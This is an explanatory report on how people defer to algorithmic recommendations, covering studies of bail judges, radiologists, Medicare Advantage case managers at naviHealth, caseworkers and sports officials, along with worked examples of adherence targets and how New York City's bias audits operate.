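Moving the threshold to 0.53, the best choice given the penalty, recovers only about 6% of the loss from the penalty. Adding the "don't know" option helps much more, mostly because three messages carry more information than two, which would help even without a penalty. It also more than halves the loss from the penalty, from 0.011 to 0.005. Even with the penalty, the judge does far better with recommendations than without them in this case, because the algorithm has important information that the judge lacks.

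The proposal to recommend detention less often rests on several assumptions. Apart from what both can see, the judge's information and the algorithm's must be independent, and each must be reducible to a single number that rises with risk. The judge must also understand the new rule, because a recommendation to detain is stronger evidence of danger when the algorithm makes it less often. McLaughlin and Spiess prove the general result only for small penalties. A designer would also need to know roughly how large the penalty is, which is hard to measure.

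McLaughlin and Spiess prove that some rule with a "don't know" option does at least as well as the better of the judge alone and the algorithm alone. The proof assumes that judges face no penalty when the algorithm gives no recommendation. That may be false, because a critic could still ask why a judge released someone whom even the algorithm would not clear.

Many judges and doctors see a risk score with no explicit recommendation, but a high score can act as one. In these settings, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest withholding scores in the middle of the range. Because this removes information, it would hurt a judge who felt no penalty for going against the score. It can help a judge who does feel one, because middling scores give little guidance but may still push the judge towards detention. The judge has to interpret a missing score as an average of the withheld range, and that average must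 not itself imply a recommendation. If the score still exists in a database, a lawyer could ask for it later.

All of these remedies assume that the penalty is fixed and that the judge's private information is worth protecting. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), found that 90% of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, which is a reason to doubt the value of that information. For such judges, a penalty that discourages overrides might improve decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess also accept that a penalty can help if judges and the designer disagree about how bad each kind of error is. Where overrides are valuable, it may be simpler to reduce the penalty, for example by reviewing accepted recommendations as often as overrides.

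### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Albright tested whether a recommendation affects judges who already have the algorithm's prediction. In Kentucky, a points system rated each defendant's risk as low, moderate or high, and court officers could give the judge this rating by phone. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money for bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how the system calculated risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

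Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points more in low- and moderate-risk cases, from a baseline of 31%, than in high-risk cases. This figure overstates the effect of the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the risk ratings, which they had previously been free to ignore.

To deal with this problem, Albright compared defendants on either side of the line between moderate risk (up to 13 points) and high risk (14 or more). After the law, crossing from high to moderate risk raised the chance of release without money bail by 12.7 percentage points. Before the law, it had raised the chance by 6.5 percentage points, because of the rating and differences in defendants' criminal records. The extra 6.2 percentage points are an upper estimate of the recommendation's effect. Albright estimates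 that judges used the ratings in about 80% of cases before the law, which puts the effect at 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. This is an increase of 30% to 40%, since only 16% of defendants with a score of 14 were released without money bail.

Albright also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk points. Judges could see without a rating that these people were low risk, but the share released without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

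Albright's explanation is that, under the law, the legislature might take some of the blame for a bad release. This differs slightly from Δ_II in the model, because Kentucky's law never recommended detention and so could not punish judges for ignoring such a recommendation. It may instead have reduced the harm to judges from errors they made when following the recommendation to release. In the invented example, if a recommendation to release reduced the judge's loss for a bad release from 3 to 2, the threshold would rise from 25% to 33%.

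The study provides stronger evidence against information as the explanation than for blame, which Albright did not measure. Judges could also see from the law what the legislature wanted, and some may have complied for that reason. Others may have found it easier to accept a recommendation than to explain why they rejected it, although the explanation took only a few words.

The effect on jail populations was apparently much smaller. The American Constitution Society (2018) reported that risk assessment reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed recommendations. This is compatible with Albright's result, which concerns the first bail decision, because some of the people whom judges released without money bail might otherwise have paid bail and gone home.

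### How jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

Experiments with mock jurors measure blame directly. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study by Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 people read about two lawsuits against radiologists who had missed something on a scan. The researchers varied whether an AI system had also examined the scan and what it had found. The table gives some results for the case of a patient with bleeding in the brain.

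| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
| --- | --- |
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned its false omission rate | about 33% |

The false omission rate is the share of the scans the AI cleared that contain an abnormality. Learning this rate made participants more lenient towards a radiologist who, like the AI, had missed a bleed, perhaps because it helped them see the bleed as hard to detect. Bernstein says participants who learned about the AI's errors were also more sympathetic to radiologists who had contradicted it. He suspects people otherwise assume the AI gets everything right.

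One group read about a radiologist working without AI. Compared with that group, the penalty for disagreeing with the AI was nearly 20 percentage points. The protection from agreeing with it was only 6 points, which could easily be chance with roughly 260 people in each group.

The model helps estimate the size of this penalty. Suppose that c_I is 1, that c_II is 3 without AI, and that a radiologist's cost from a missed bleed is proportional to the chance of losing in court. If that chance rises from 56% to 75%, the cost rises from 3 to about 4, so Δ_II is about 1. The radiologist would then order further tests once the risk of a bleed reaches 20% instead of 25%, a much smaller change than in the bail example.

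This calculation leaves out the chance that the patient sues, which may also rise when there is evidence that the AI found the problem. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images. It also cites a survey of breast radiologists in which more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

In a follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. The share who sided with the patient was 74.7% when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and 52.9% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. The lower figure is close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier study, so the extra reading may remove most of the penalty for disagreeing with the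 AI.

A second reading takes time, which reduces one of the benefits of using AI. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a second reading would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the problem. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that the fear of disagreeing with AI leads to unnecessary follow-up tests, which cost money and worry patients.

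Other experiments have tested treatment decisions. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults about a doctor who gave a cancer patient either the standard dose of a drug or a dose five times as high. An AI system had recommended one of the two doses. The patient was always harmed, and participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. They included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, whereas US courts usually leave the decision to a jury.

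The table arranges the average ratings by the treatment that the doctor gave.

| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Higher dose, AI agreed | Higher dose, AI disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

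Every group rated the doctor as more reasonable when the AI had recommended the dose the doctor gave, whether standard or higher. In the 2020 sample, the AI's agreement raised the rating by 1.22 points for both doses, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68. A doctor who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice received a lower rating than one who followed its advice to give the higher dose.

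Tacconelli and colleagues present their US result as a successful replication. The pattern is the same, but the AI's agreement made a difference of only 0.42 points in 2023, about a third as much as in 2020. The drop may be due to changed attitudes to AI, or to differences in the samples or the wording. When the dose was unusual, the AI's agreement mattered considerably to German doctors (0.76 points) but hardly at all to German adults (0.07).

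These experiments did not include a comparison case of a doctor working without AI, so they can't show whether agreeing with the AI protects doctors from blame or disagreeing with it brings a penalty. Participants in all the studies also read short descriptions and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear from opposing experts and discuss the case with each other. An expert who explained why the AI was likely to be wrong might reduce the penalty considerably.

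### Telling blame from information and effort

People may follow a wrong recommendation even when they don't risk a lawsuit. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* reports an experiment in which radiologists looked for signs of lung cancer on chest X-rays. Their false negative rate was 2.7% without AI, but rose to between 20.7% and 33.0% when the AI wrongly reported no abnormality. Their false positive rate rose from 51.4% without AI to at least 80.5% when the AI wrongly reported an abnormality. The readings were for research, so fear of legal blame is unlikely to explain the increases, although habits from clinical practice may have contributed.

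An experiment could separate the three reasons for following advice by changing one at a time. If people override more often after learning that nobody else will see the recommendation, they were probably avoiding blame. If they override more often when the evidence is easier to check, they were probably saving effort. If they follow a recommendation less often when they already know all the information it is based on, they were using it as information.

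Accountability can either increase or reduce over-reliance, depending on why a person follows an algorithm's advice. Someone who follows it to save effort may check it more carefully if they have to answer for the result, but someone who follows it to avoid blame may override it even less often.

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own search for information. It can lead people to miss a problem that the aid didn't report, or to follow the aid when better evidence contradicts it. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that participants in a simulated flight task made fewer errors of both kinds when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as speed, did not reduce these errors.

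Participants who were accountable for accuracy had a reason to check the aid whether or not they followed it. But an employer that reviews only overrides gives its staff an incentive to accept every recommendation, because they can then avoid review entirely.

Accountability may also have less effect on professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots in airline-style cockpits and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often, whatever the researchers had told them. But careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to double-check, so encouraging pilots to feel accountable might not change how they work.

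## What happens when people are measured against an algorithm

Some employers go beyond reviewing overrides and judge their staff against an algorithm's outputs. This can be fair when the algorithm measures the right answer, as a camera does when it records where a tennis ball landed. It is much riskier when the algorithm only predicts an outcome or recommends an action, because good work may look like failure.

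### Length-of-stay targets at naviHealth

Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the US public health insurance mainly for people over 65. Many of its members need rehabilitation in a nursing home after a hospital stay, and their insurer decides how long to pay for it. naviHealth manages this care for several insurers. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought the company in 2020. naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, compares each patient with similar people in a database of 6 million and predicts how long the patient will need to stay.

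Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents with targets for naviHealth's case managers. They collect a patient's medical records, run the algorithm and recommend either more care or an end to payment. One of the company's physicians then makes the final decision. In 2022, the target was to keep stays within 3% of the length the algorithm predicted. In 2023, it fell to less than 1%.

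The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so a short stay could make up for a long one, but the margin was very small. If the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay no more than 101 days between them. Ross and Herman watched one case manager who had 27 patients, and the algorithm predicted 17 days for one of them. If it had predicted 17 days for all 27, the total would have been 459 days, leaving fewer than five extra days for the whole group.

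Such a target would be hard to meet even if the algorithm were unbiased. Suppose the time patients need differs from the prediction with a standard deviation of 8 days (an invented figure), and that the errors are independent and average zero. The total for 27 patients then has a standard deviation of about 42 days (8 × √27), roughly nine times the margin. A case manager who let every patient stay exactly as long as necessary would miss the target about 46% of the time. With 300 patients, the case manager would still miss it about 36% of the time. Missing the target is therefore weak evidence that someone approved unnecessary care.

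Former case managers told Ross and Herman that supervisors watched the length-of-stay figures closely and that people who missed the target risked losing their jobs. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her for missing her performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, but she had also missed paperwork deadlines. The article relies on three former employees, two of them anonymous, so it can't show how common such pressure was. The documents are better evidence that the target existed than of how it affected patients.

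UnitedHealth replied that its medical directors decide when to deny coverage, using Medicare's criteria and not the algorithm or a performance goal. A spokesperson said the 1% target was one of several measures and used company-wide data. The spokesperson added that supervisors would look for the reasons when case managers missed the target, and that nobody applied it to an individual patient's care.

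Even if that reply is true, the target could affect care, because a physician who makes every final decision may still depend on case managers to argue for more time. The former case managers said that physicians rejected most requests for longer stays and that some colleagues hesitated to make them. In 2021, after staff complained that one physician kept overturning their recommendations, a supervisor admitted that the physician was not necessarily reading everything the staff wrote.

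The target also makes it harder to tell whether the algorithm is accurate. Many patients leave when their insurer stops paying, so if staff end payment on the predicted date, the stays will match the predictions even when patients needed longer. If the company then adds those stays to its database, it will base future predictions on them. naviHealth could not point Ross and Herman to any peer-reviewed study of the algorithm's accuracy.

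Appeals are a more independent check. Federal records show that insurers or outside reviewers eventually reverse most denials of nursing home care, according to Ross and Herman. The reversal rate probably overstates the share of all denials that were wrong, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But naviHealth seems to have judged staff by how often their patients appealed. Lynch said a supervisor told her that her patients appealed too often. A case manager can reduce the number of appeals by making better recommendations, but also by discouraging patients from appealing. naviHealth said it asked patients why they had appealed in order to improve its service.

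Since January 2024, Medicare's rules have required these insurers to consider each patient's circumstances. The agency that runs Medicare told STAT that insurers may use an algorithm to help predict the length of a stay but may not end care because of the prediction alone. A regulator who reads only patients' files may struggle to enforce this, because pressure on case managers might not appear in them.

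### The Senate investigation and the lawsuit

In October 2024, a U.S. Senate subcommittee published *Refusal of Recovery*, its majority staff's report on how Medicare Advantage insurers handle care after a hospital stay. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the report confirmed that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019.

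The increase does not show how much effect the targets had on their own. The documents that STAT obtained set targets for 2022 and 2023, and naviHealth was also restricting care in other ways. For example, Ross and Herman found rules that sent requests from most permanent nursing home residents straight to a physician. Current and former employees said physicians usually denied these requests, but naviHealth disputed this.

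The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in 2023. A judge dismissed several of their claims but let them argue that the company broke its contract, which said that clinical staff and physicians would decide claims. In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records, going back to November 2017, of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommend how long care should last. These records could show whether the company punished staff for missing the target, much more reliably than interviews could.

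As of September 2026, the District Court had not ruled on whether the algorithm replaced physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth Group denies any liability in its *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint* (2026). In September, the court allowed the company to add a defence under the filed rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over rates that a regulator has approved. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, the court gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of other patients, and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. These dates may have changed, because the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) from September asked both sides to propose new ones.

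### Pressure without a numerical target

People may feel that their employer judges them by an algorithm even when nobody has set a target. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer a child-welfare hotline see a risk score for each family and decide whether to investigate. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) interviewed these screeners and observed them at work. Some felt that managers were watching how often they disagreed with the score.

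Yet there is evidence that the screeners' disagreement with the tool was valuable. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the same county's tool during a period when a technical fault made it display some incorrect scores. Screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides required a supervisor's approval. They presumably noticed that the score didn't match other information, such as what the caller had told them.

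Screeners can catch some errors and still feel pressure to let others pass. The screeners in the 2020 study were a partial safeguard against a fault in the software, and an employer could lose that protection by discouraging disagreement. The study can't show how many more errors they would have caught without the approval rule.

A form can also make disagreeing with an algorithm take more effort. In 2024, the campaign group Privacy International published documents about a tool that the UK Home Office uses to recommend action in immigration cases. The Guardian reported that officials had to explain in writing why they rejected certain recommendations, but could accept one with a click. The required explanation resembles the fixed penalty for each override in McLaughlin and Spiess's model.

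Asking for explanations is useful because they can reveal what the tool gets wrong. The Home Office could keep this benefit and remove the one-sided burden by asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, whether or not the official accepted the recommendation.

### Predictions as a standard for caseworkers

The clearest experimental evidence comes from an employment service in the Swiss canton of Fribourg. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) analysed a 2013–2014 trial in which an algorithm predicted how long each new job seeker would be unemployed. The service wanted its caseworkers to identify people at risk of long unemployment and help them early. The trial covered 86 caseworkers and 3,183 job seekers, and each caseworker saw the prediction for a random half of their own cases.

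Official guidelines recommended fewer meetings for the most employable job seekers, but showing caseworkers the algorithm's predictions had the opposite effect. When the algorithm predicted at most 90 days of unemployment, showing the prediction raised the chance of a second meeting within a month by about 6 percentage points. It made little difference for people with longer predictions.

Arni and Körtner argue that caseworkers were trying to avoid blame. Without a prediction, a supervisor can't easily tell whether someone remains unemployed because the case is hard or because the caseworker did too little. If the algorithm has predicted 60 days and the person is still unemployed after 200, the caseworker looks responsible. When the prediction is long, the caseworker has an excuse and is under less pressure to help. Supervisors could compare these caseworkers' results with the algorithm's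 forecast, but the caseworkers had no recommendation to follow or reject, unlike the judges in the model of overrides.

Two findings fit this explanation. First, the increase in meetings was largest, at about 13 percentage points, when the algorithm's estimate and the one the caseworker had given before seeing it were both short. A caseworker in that case would expect extra effort to help the person find work on time. Second, without the algorithm, caseworkers did not arrange more early meetings with people they expected to find work quickly, which suggests that they did not simply prefer easy cases.

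But the researchers did not measure blame, and they developed their model to explain results they had already seen. The model also assumes that supervisors could see the predictions and used them to judge performance. Caseworkers may instead have read a prediction of short unemployment as a sign that one more meeting would get the person into work. Also, only one of the four measures of effort, early meetings, clearly changed.

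After the change, the share of people with short predictions who found work within three months rose by about 7 percentage points, with no sign of lower earnings later. Job seekers with longer predictions did about as well as they would have without it. But the service still failed to direct more help to the people at greatest risk.

The algorithm was also a very poor standard for judging anyone, because it explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed. The caseworkers' own estimates explained 3.3%. A supervisor who compared results with the algorithm's predictions would mostly have rewarded or punished people for luck.

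### Umpires under machine review

Tennis officials are measured against a much better standard. In 2006, tournaments began using Hawk-Eye, a camera system, to review calls. According to its maker, it locates where a ball landed with an average error of 3.6 mm. Officials call the ball in or out without seeing the system's result. A player can then challenge the call, and if Hawk-Eye's result differs, a screen shows everyone in the stadium that the official was wrong.

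Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared officials' first calls in 109 men's matches before the challenge system and 589 matches under it. For balls landing within 20 mm of the line, the adjusted rate of calling them in rose from 42.8% to 49.0%. Within that range, the share of out balls that officials wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%, while the share of in balls they wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points.

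If an official wrongly lets play continue, a successful challenge usually settles who won the point. A wrong "out" call stops the rally, and the umpire must then decide whether to award the point or replay it, which can start another argument. Officials seem to have moved towards wrongly letting play continue, which is less awkward to correct.

The next table covers a wider band, up to 100 mm from the line, and gives unadjusted errors per 100 balls. The last column shows the errors that remained after players' challenges.

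| Error | First calls before review | First calls under review | Remaining after challenges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongly called in | 5.6 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Wrongly called out | 8.3 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Total | 13.9 | 12.5 | 9.0 |

Officials' overall error rate on first calls fell by 1.4 percentage points. After adjusting for differences between the matches, Almog and colleagues put the reduction at 1.1 points, which could be due to chance. There is no sign that officials became careless because a machine would correct them. But their error rate on serves landing within 20 mm of the line, the hardest balls to judge, rose by 7.3 points from about 32%.

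Tournaments did not adopt the system at random, so something else may have changed at the same time. Among tournaments observed both with and without review, the shift towards "in" was about 30% smaller and no longer statistically significant. Calls within the same match also support the idea that review influenced officials. They became more likely to call later close balls in after Hawk-Eye reversed an "out" call, and more likely to call them out after it reversed an "in" call.

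Baseball introduced a similar system in 2026. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls a strike if the pitch passed through the strike zone, an area above home plate, and a ball if it did not. The batter, pitcher or catcher can now have a camera system check the call. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the call is upheld.

In *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) counted 8,447 challenges up to 24 August, of which 53.6% succeeded. The success rate doesn't measure how often umpires are wrong overall, because players challenge the calls they think are wrong. Players also miss or let pass many mistakes. The batting side challenged only 19% to 30% of calls that were wrong by one to three inches.

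In 2026, the strike zone that umpires called moved closer to the machine's than the trend from 2015 to 2025 would predict. The change was largest at the bottom and outer edges, where umpires had been calling strikes on pitches outside the machine's zone. For every type of pitch, they made this mistake at least 30% less often than their 2015–2025 average, although part of that improvement began before 2026. The opposite mistake, calling a ball on a pitch inside the zone, did not become less common overall. Umpires moved their boundary inwards, but they did not become more consistent around it than the earlier trend would suggest.

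The challenge system may not explain all of the improvement. Baseball also adopted a new definition of the strike zone in 2026, a flat rectangle whose top and bottom depend on the batter's height. Lee and colleagues measured every season against one fixed zone and adjusted for changes in the official one. But all umpires received the new definition and the challenge system at the same time, so the data can't separate the effect of public correction from the effect of umpires trying to apply the new rule.

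Individual corrections affected umpires' later calls only briefly. When the machine changed a ball to a strike, the umpire called a slightly larger strike zone at that edge for the rest of the game. The response to changes from strike to ball was less certain, and neither response was detectable at the start of the umpire's next game.

Hawk-Eye is accurate enough that agreement with it is a good measure of an official's accuracy, and baseball's system ultimately determines what counts as a strike. Even so, the change in the kinds of mistakes tennis officials made was clearer than any change in the number. naviHealth's case managers faced a harder problem, because agreeing with a prediction could harm a patient who needed more time.

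### What an adherence target does to accuracy

An employer may set a target for how often people agree with the algorithm. In the earlier invented example, the algorithm is right 90% of the time, the person is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, so the two agree in 74 cases out of 100. In the other 26, the algorithm is right 18 times and the person 8 times.

If the employer demands an adherence rate of 97%, the person must follow the algorithm in 23 of the 26 disagreements. If they choose those 23 at random, they are right in 72 + 18 × (23/26) + 8 × (3/26) cases, or about 89 out of 100. This is much better than the 80 they would get right alone, but the number of algorithm errors they correct falls from 8 to about 1.

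The result also depends on whether people know when to disagree. In the version with private information, the person feels sure in half of the cases and is right in 95% of those, compared with 65% of the rest. Before deferring to the algorithm, they still agree with it in 74 of every 100 cases. Of the 26 disagreements, 7 occur when they feel sure and 19 when they feel unsure.

| What the person does when they disagree | Adherence rate | Final accuracy | Algorithm errors corrected per 100 cases |
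| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never gives way | 74% | 80% | 8.0 |
| Gives way in 19 of 26, at random | 93% | 87% | 2.2 |
| Gives way only when unsure | 93% | 92.5% | 4.8 |
| Gives way in 23 of 26, at random | 97% | 89% | 0.9 |
| Gives way when unsure and in 4 of the 7 cases when sure | 97% | 91% | 2.0 |
| Always gives way | 100% | 90% | 0 |

The best policy is to follow the algorithm 93% of the time, so a 97% target makes a skilled person less accurate. For someone who can't tell when to override the algorithm, the target raises accuracy from 80% to 89%, but full delegation would reach 90% without paying anyone to check. The employer can't tell these two people apart by adherence rate alone, because their accuracy differs by more than 5 points even when both follow the algorithm 93% of the time.

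An adherence target is also dangerous if the algorithm gets worse. Suppose a software fault reduces its accuracy to 70%. A person who decides independently would then agree with it 62% of the time instead of 74%, and a manager could notice the drop. Under the target, adherence stays at 97% while final accuracy falls to about 71%, well below the 80% the person would achieve alone. The behavior of screeners in Allegheny County suggests that people can respond to such a fault if they are free to disagree.

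### Where pressure to follow the algorithm can help

The example also supports setting a target. When people override an algorithm without good reason, reducing overrides improves decisions, and there is evidence that many real overrides are poor.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers could hire people whom the test ranked below other applicants. Among managers with similar applicants, those who seemed to make more of these exceptions hired people who left sooner. If managers had made exceptions because they noticed something the test missed, those who made more should have ended up with better staff.

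This is good evidence that many exceptions were mistakes, at least for a firm that wants people to stay. Some managers may have cared more about qualities that length of employment doesn't measure. The result is also an average across managers, so some may have made good exceptions.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that most bail judges' overrides of an algorithm were no better than random. The 10% of judges who improved on the algorithm seemed to make more use of relevant information it lacked and to react less to striking recent events.

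A single target for all of these judges would improve most of them and hold back the best. An employer with enough data could give people more or less freedom to override the algorithm, depending on how their past overrides turned out. Without enough data for that, a target may still be better than unrestricted overrides if the algorithm predicts the right outcome and someone keeps checking its accuracy. naviHealth's target would not meet these conditions, since the company had no published test of its algorithm and stays could match the predictions simply because payment had stopped.

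Employers may be able to increase adherence to an algorithm's recommendations without setting a target. At Zara, adherence rose in franchise countries after a new display let managers compare their results with the previous year's, though the display may not have caused the increase.

### When an adherence rate is informative

A very high adherence rate limits how many errors people can be correcting. If people override a share *q* of an algorithm's yes-or-no outputs, and *q* is smaller than the algorithm's error rate, their final accuracy must be within *q* of the algorithm's own. If the algorithm is 90% accurate and people follow it 97% of the time, their accuracy is between 87% and 93%. If they follow it 99% of the time, their accuracy is between 89% and 91%, and at least nine in ten of the algorithm's errors go through. With adherence that high, an organisation can't claim that its staff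 catch most of the algorithm's mistakes, however carefully they work.

At lower adherence rates, the range is too wide to be informative. At 90%, for example, it runs from 80% to 100%. The adherence rate is more useful if people record their own answer before seeing the algorithm's. A change in the rate over time can also warn of a problem, as in the example of the software fault, but only if staff have no reason to keep the rate steady. Once their pay or job depends on the rate, a stable one may mean only that they are meeting the target.

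To find out whether overrides are worthwhile, an organisation has to check how often they are right. For yes-or-no decisions where both kinds of error are equally serious, overriding improves accuracy if more than half of the overrides are correct. Where outcomes are available, it takes about 100 overrides to distinguish a person whose overrides are right 60% of the time from one who is guessing, because the 10-point difference is then twice the standard error.

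In the invented example, someone who overrode the algorithm every time they disagreed with it would produce 100 overrides in about 385 cases. Under a 97% target, producing 100 overrides would take more than 3,300 cases, so an employer that sets the target first may wait years to learn whether the target was a good idea.

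## How algorithm audits work and what they miss

An employer that checks its staff's overrides learns something useful, but applicants, patients and regulators still have to trust the employer's account of the result. An algorithm audit should give them better evidence if the auditor reports to people who can act on the findings.

### The steps of an audit

Suppose a supermarket chain uses software to score job applications and interviews the people with the highest scores. An auditor first decides whether to examine only the software or also the recruiters who read its scores, and whether to cover one kind of job or all of them. An audit that leaves out the recruiters won't show whether they ignore high scores from certain applicants.

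The auditor then needs criteria specific enough to test. "The software should be fair" is too vague, but anyone with the right records can check whether the software selects women at least 80% as often as men.

How much the auditor can find out depends on access. An auditor who can only submit applications and read the scores may discover that people with gaps in their employment history get low scores. With the training data, the auditor may also discover why. For instance, the chain may have rejected such people in the past.

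An auditor may test an algorithm by running calculations on its past decisions, trying it on made-up cases or interviewing staff. The consequences depend on who reads the auditor's report. A manager can postpone a launch and a regulator can impose a fine, but the report may not change anything if nobody has to respond to it.

Ordinary software testing doesn't replace these steps. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a power plant that generates electricity reliably but pollutes its surroundings.

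### Who does the auditing

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, recommend internal audits, in which a company's employees check a product against its stated principles before launch. Employees can examine training data and unfinished versions of a model, which companies often protect as trade secrets. They can also persuade the company to abandon a product before it harms anyone, whereas outside auditors usually start after launch.

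A weakness of internal audits is that the company chooses the principles, employs the auditors and decides whether to act on their findings. Raji and colleagues therefore present them as a complement to outside audits. An outside auditor can later use the internal team's documents if the company shares them.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes an outside audit modelled on financial audits. In this "criterion audit", an independent auditor determines whether a system meets the requirements of a law or another standard. The criteria must be public, auditors need standardised training and accreditation, and readers must be able to see at least part of the results. Lam and colleagues also want a definite outcome, such as a pass or fail, so that readers know how to respond.

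The auditor can either test the system directly or check the quality of tests the client has already run. Direct testing protects better against rubber-stamping. Lam and colleagues chose the second approach, however, because it is more efficient for large clients and because auditors may not judge their own tests impartially. But an auditor who relies on the client's tests may never learn of those that went badly. Lam and colleagues were all affiliated with BABL AI, a company that sells audits, so they know the practical difficulties but also have a commercial interest in which approach auditors use.

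Journalists, researchers and campaigners also investigate systems without the owner's cooperation. Raji and colleagues cite a test of facial analysis systems that revealed large differences in error rates between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. Lam and colleagues doubt that such work counts as auditing, since the investigators lack proper access, but they agree it can expose flaws. The Michigan researchers who tested Epic's sepsis model had better access to data than most outsiders because their hospital held the patients' records.

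| | Internal audit | Assurance audit | Outside investigation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auditor | Employees | Independent firm or agency | Researchers, journalists, campaigners |
| Usual timing | Before launch | When a law or standard requires it | After launch |
| Access | Data, models and staff | What the client or the law provides | Often outputs only |
| Criteria | The company's principles | A law or published standard | The investigators' choice |
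| Main audience | Management | Regulators and the public | The public |

### New York City's bias audits

In 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded. The responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), says in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* that enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

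Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, an employer may use an automated tool to screen people for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor must not have helped develop, sell or use the tool, and must not work for, or have a financial interest in, the employer or the vendor.

The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers can therefore use the same software for the same kind of job and have different obligations. An employer that officially treats the score as one of two equal factors can consider itself outside the law, even if its recruiters follow the score almost every time. Their adherence rate would help to show how much the score counts in practice, but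 the law doesn't require employers to report it.

The auditor must calculate an impact ratio for each sex, for each of seven racial and ethnic categories, and for each combination of the two. The data should normally come from real use of the tool, and several employers may pool their data. An auditor may use other data, which the rules call test data, only if there isn't enough real data for a statistically significant audit.

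The employer must publish the ratios, the number of applicants in each group and the number left out because their sex or race was unknown. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. An employer that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

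However, the law sets no minimum for the ratio. In one example in the rules, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer that published this result would have met the audit requirement and could keep using the tool under this law, though other laws against discrimination would still apply.

### How to calculate an impact ratio

An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. Here is an invented example.

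| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 500 | 200 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Second | 300 | 90 | 30% | 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 |

US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues point out in *Auditing the Audits* that this "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal standard for discrimination. The second group's ratio of 0.75 is below 0.8, which would be a reason to investigate.

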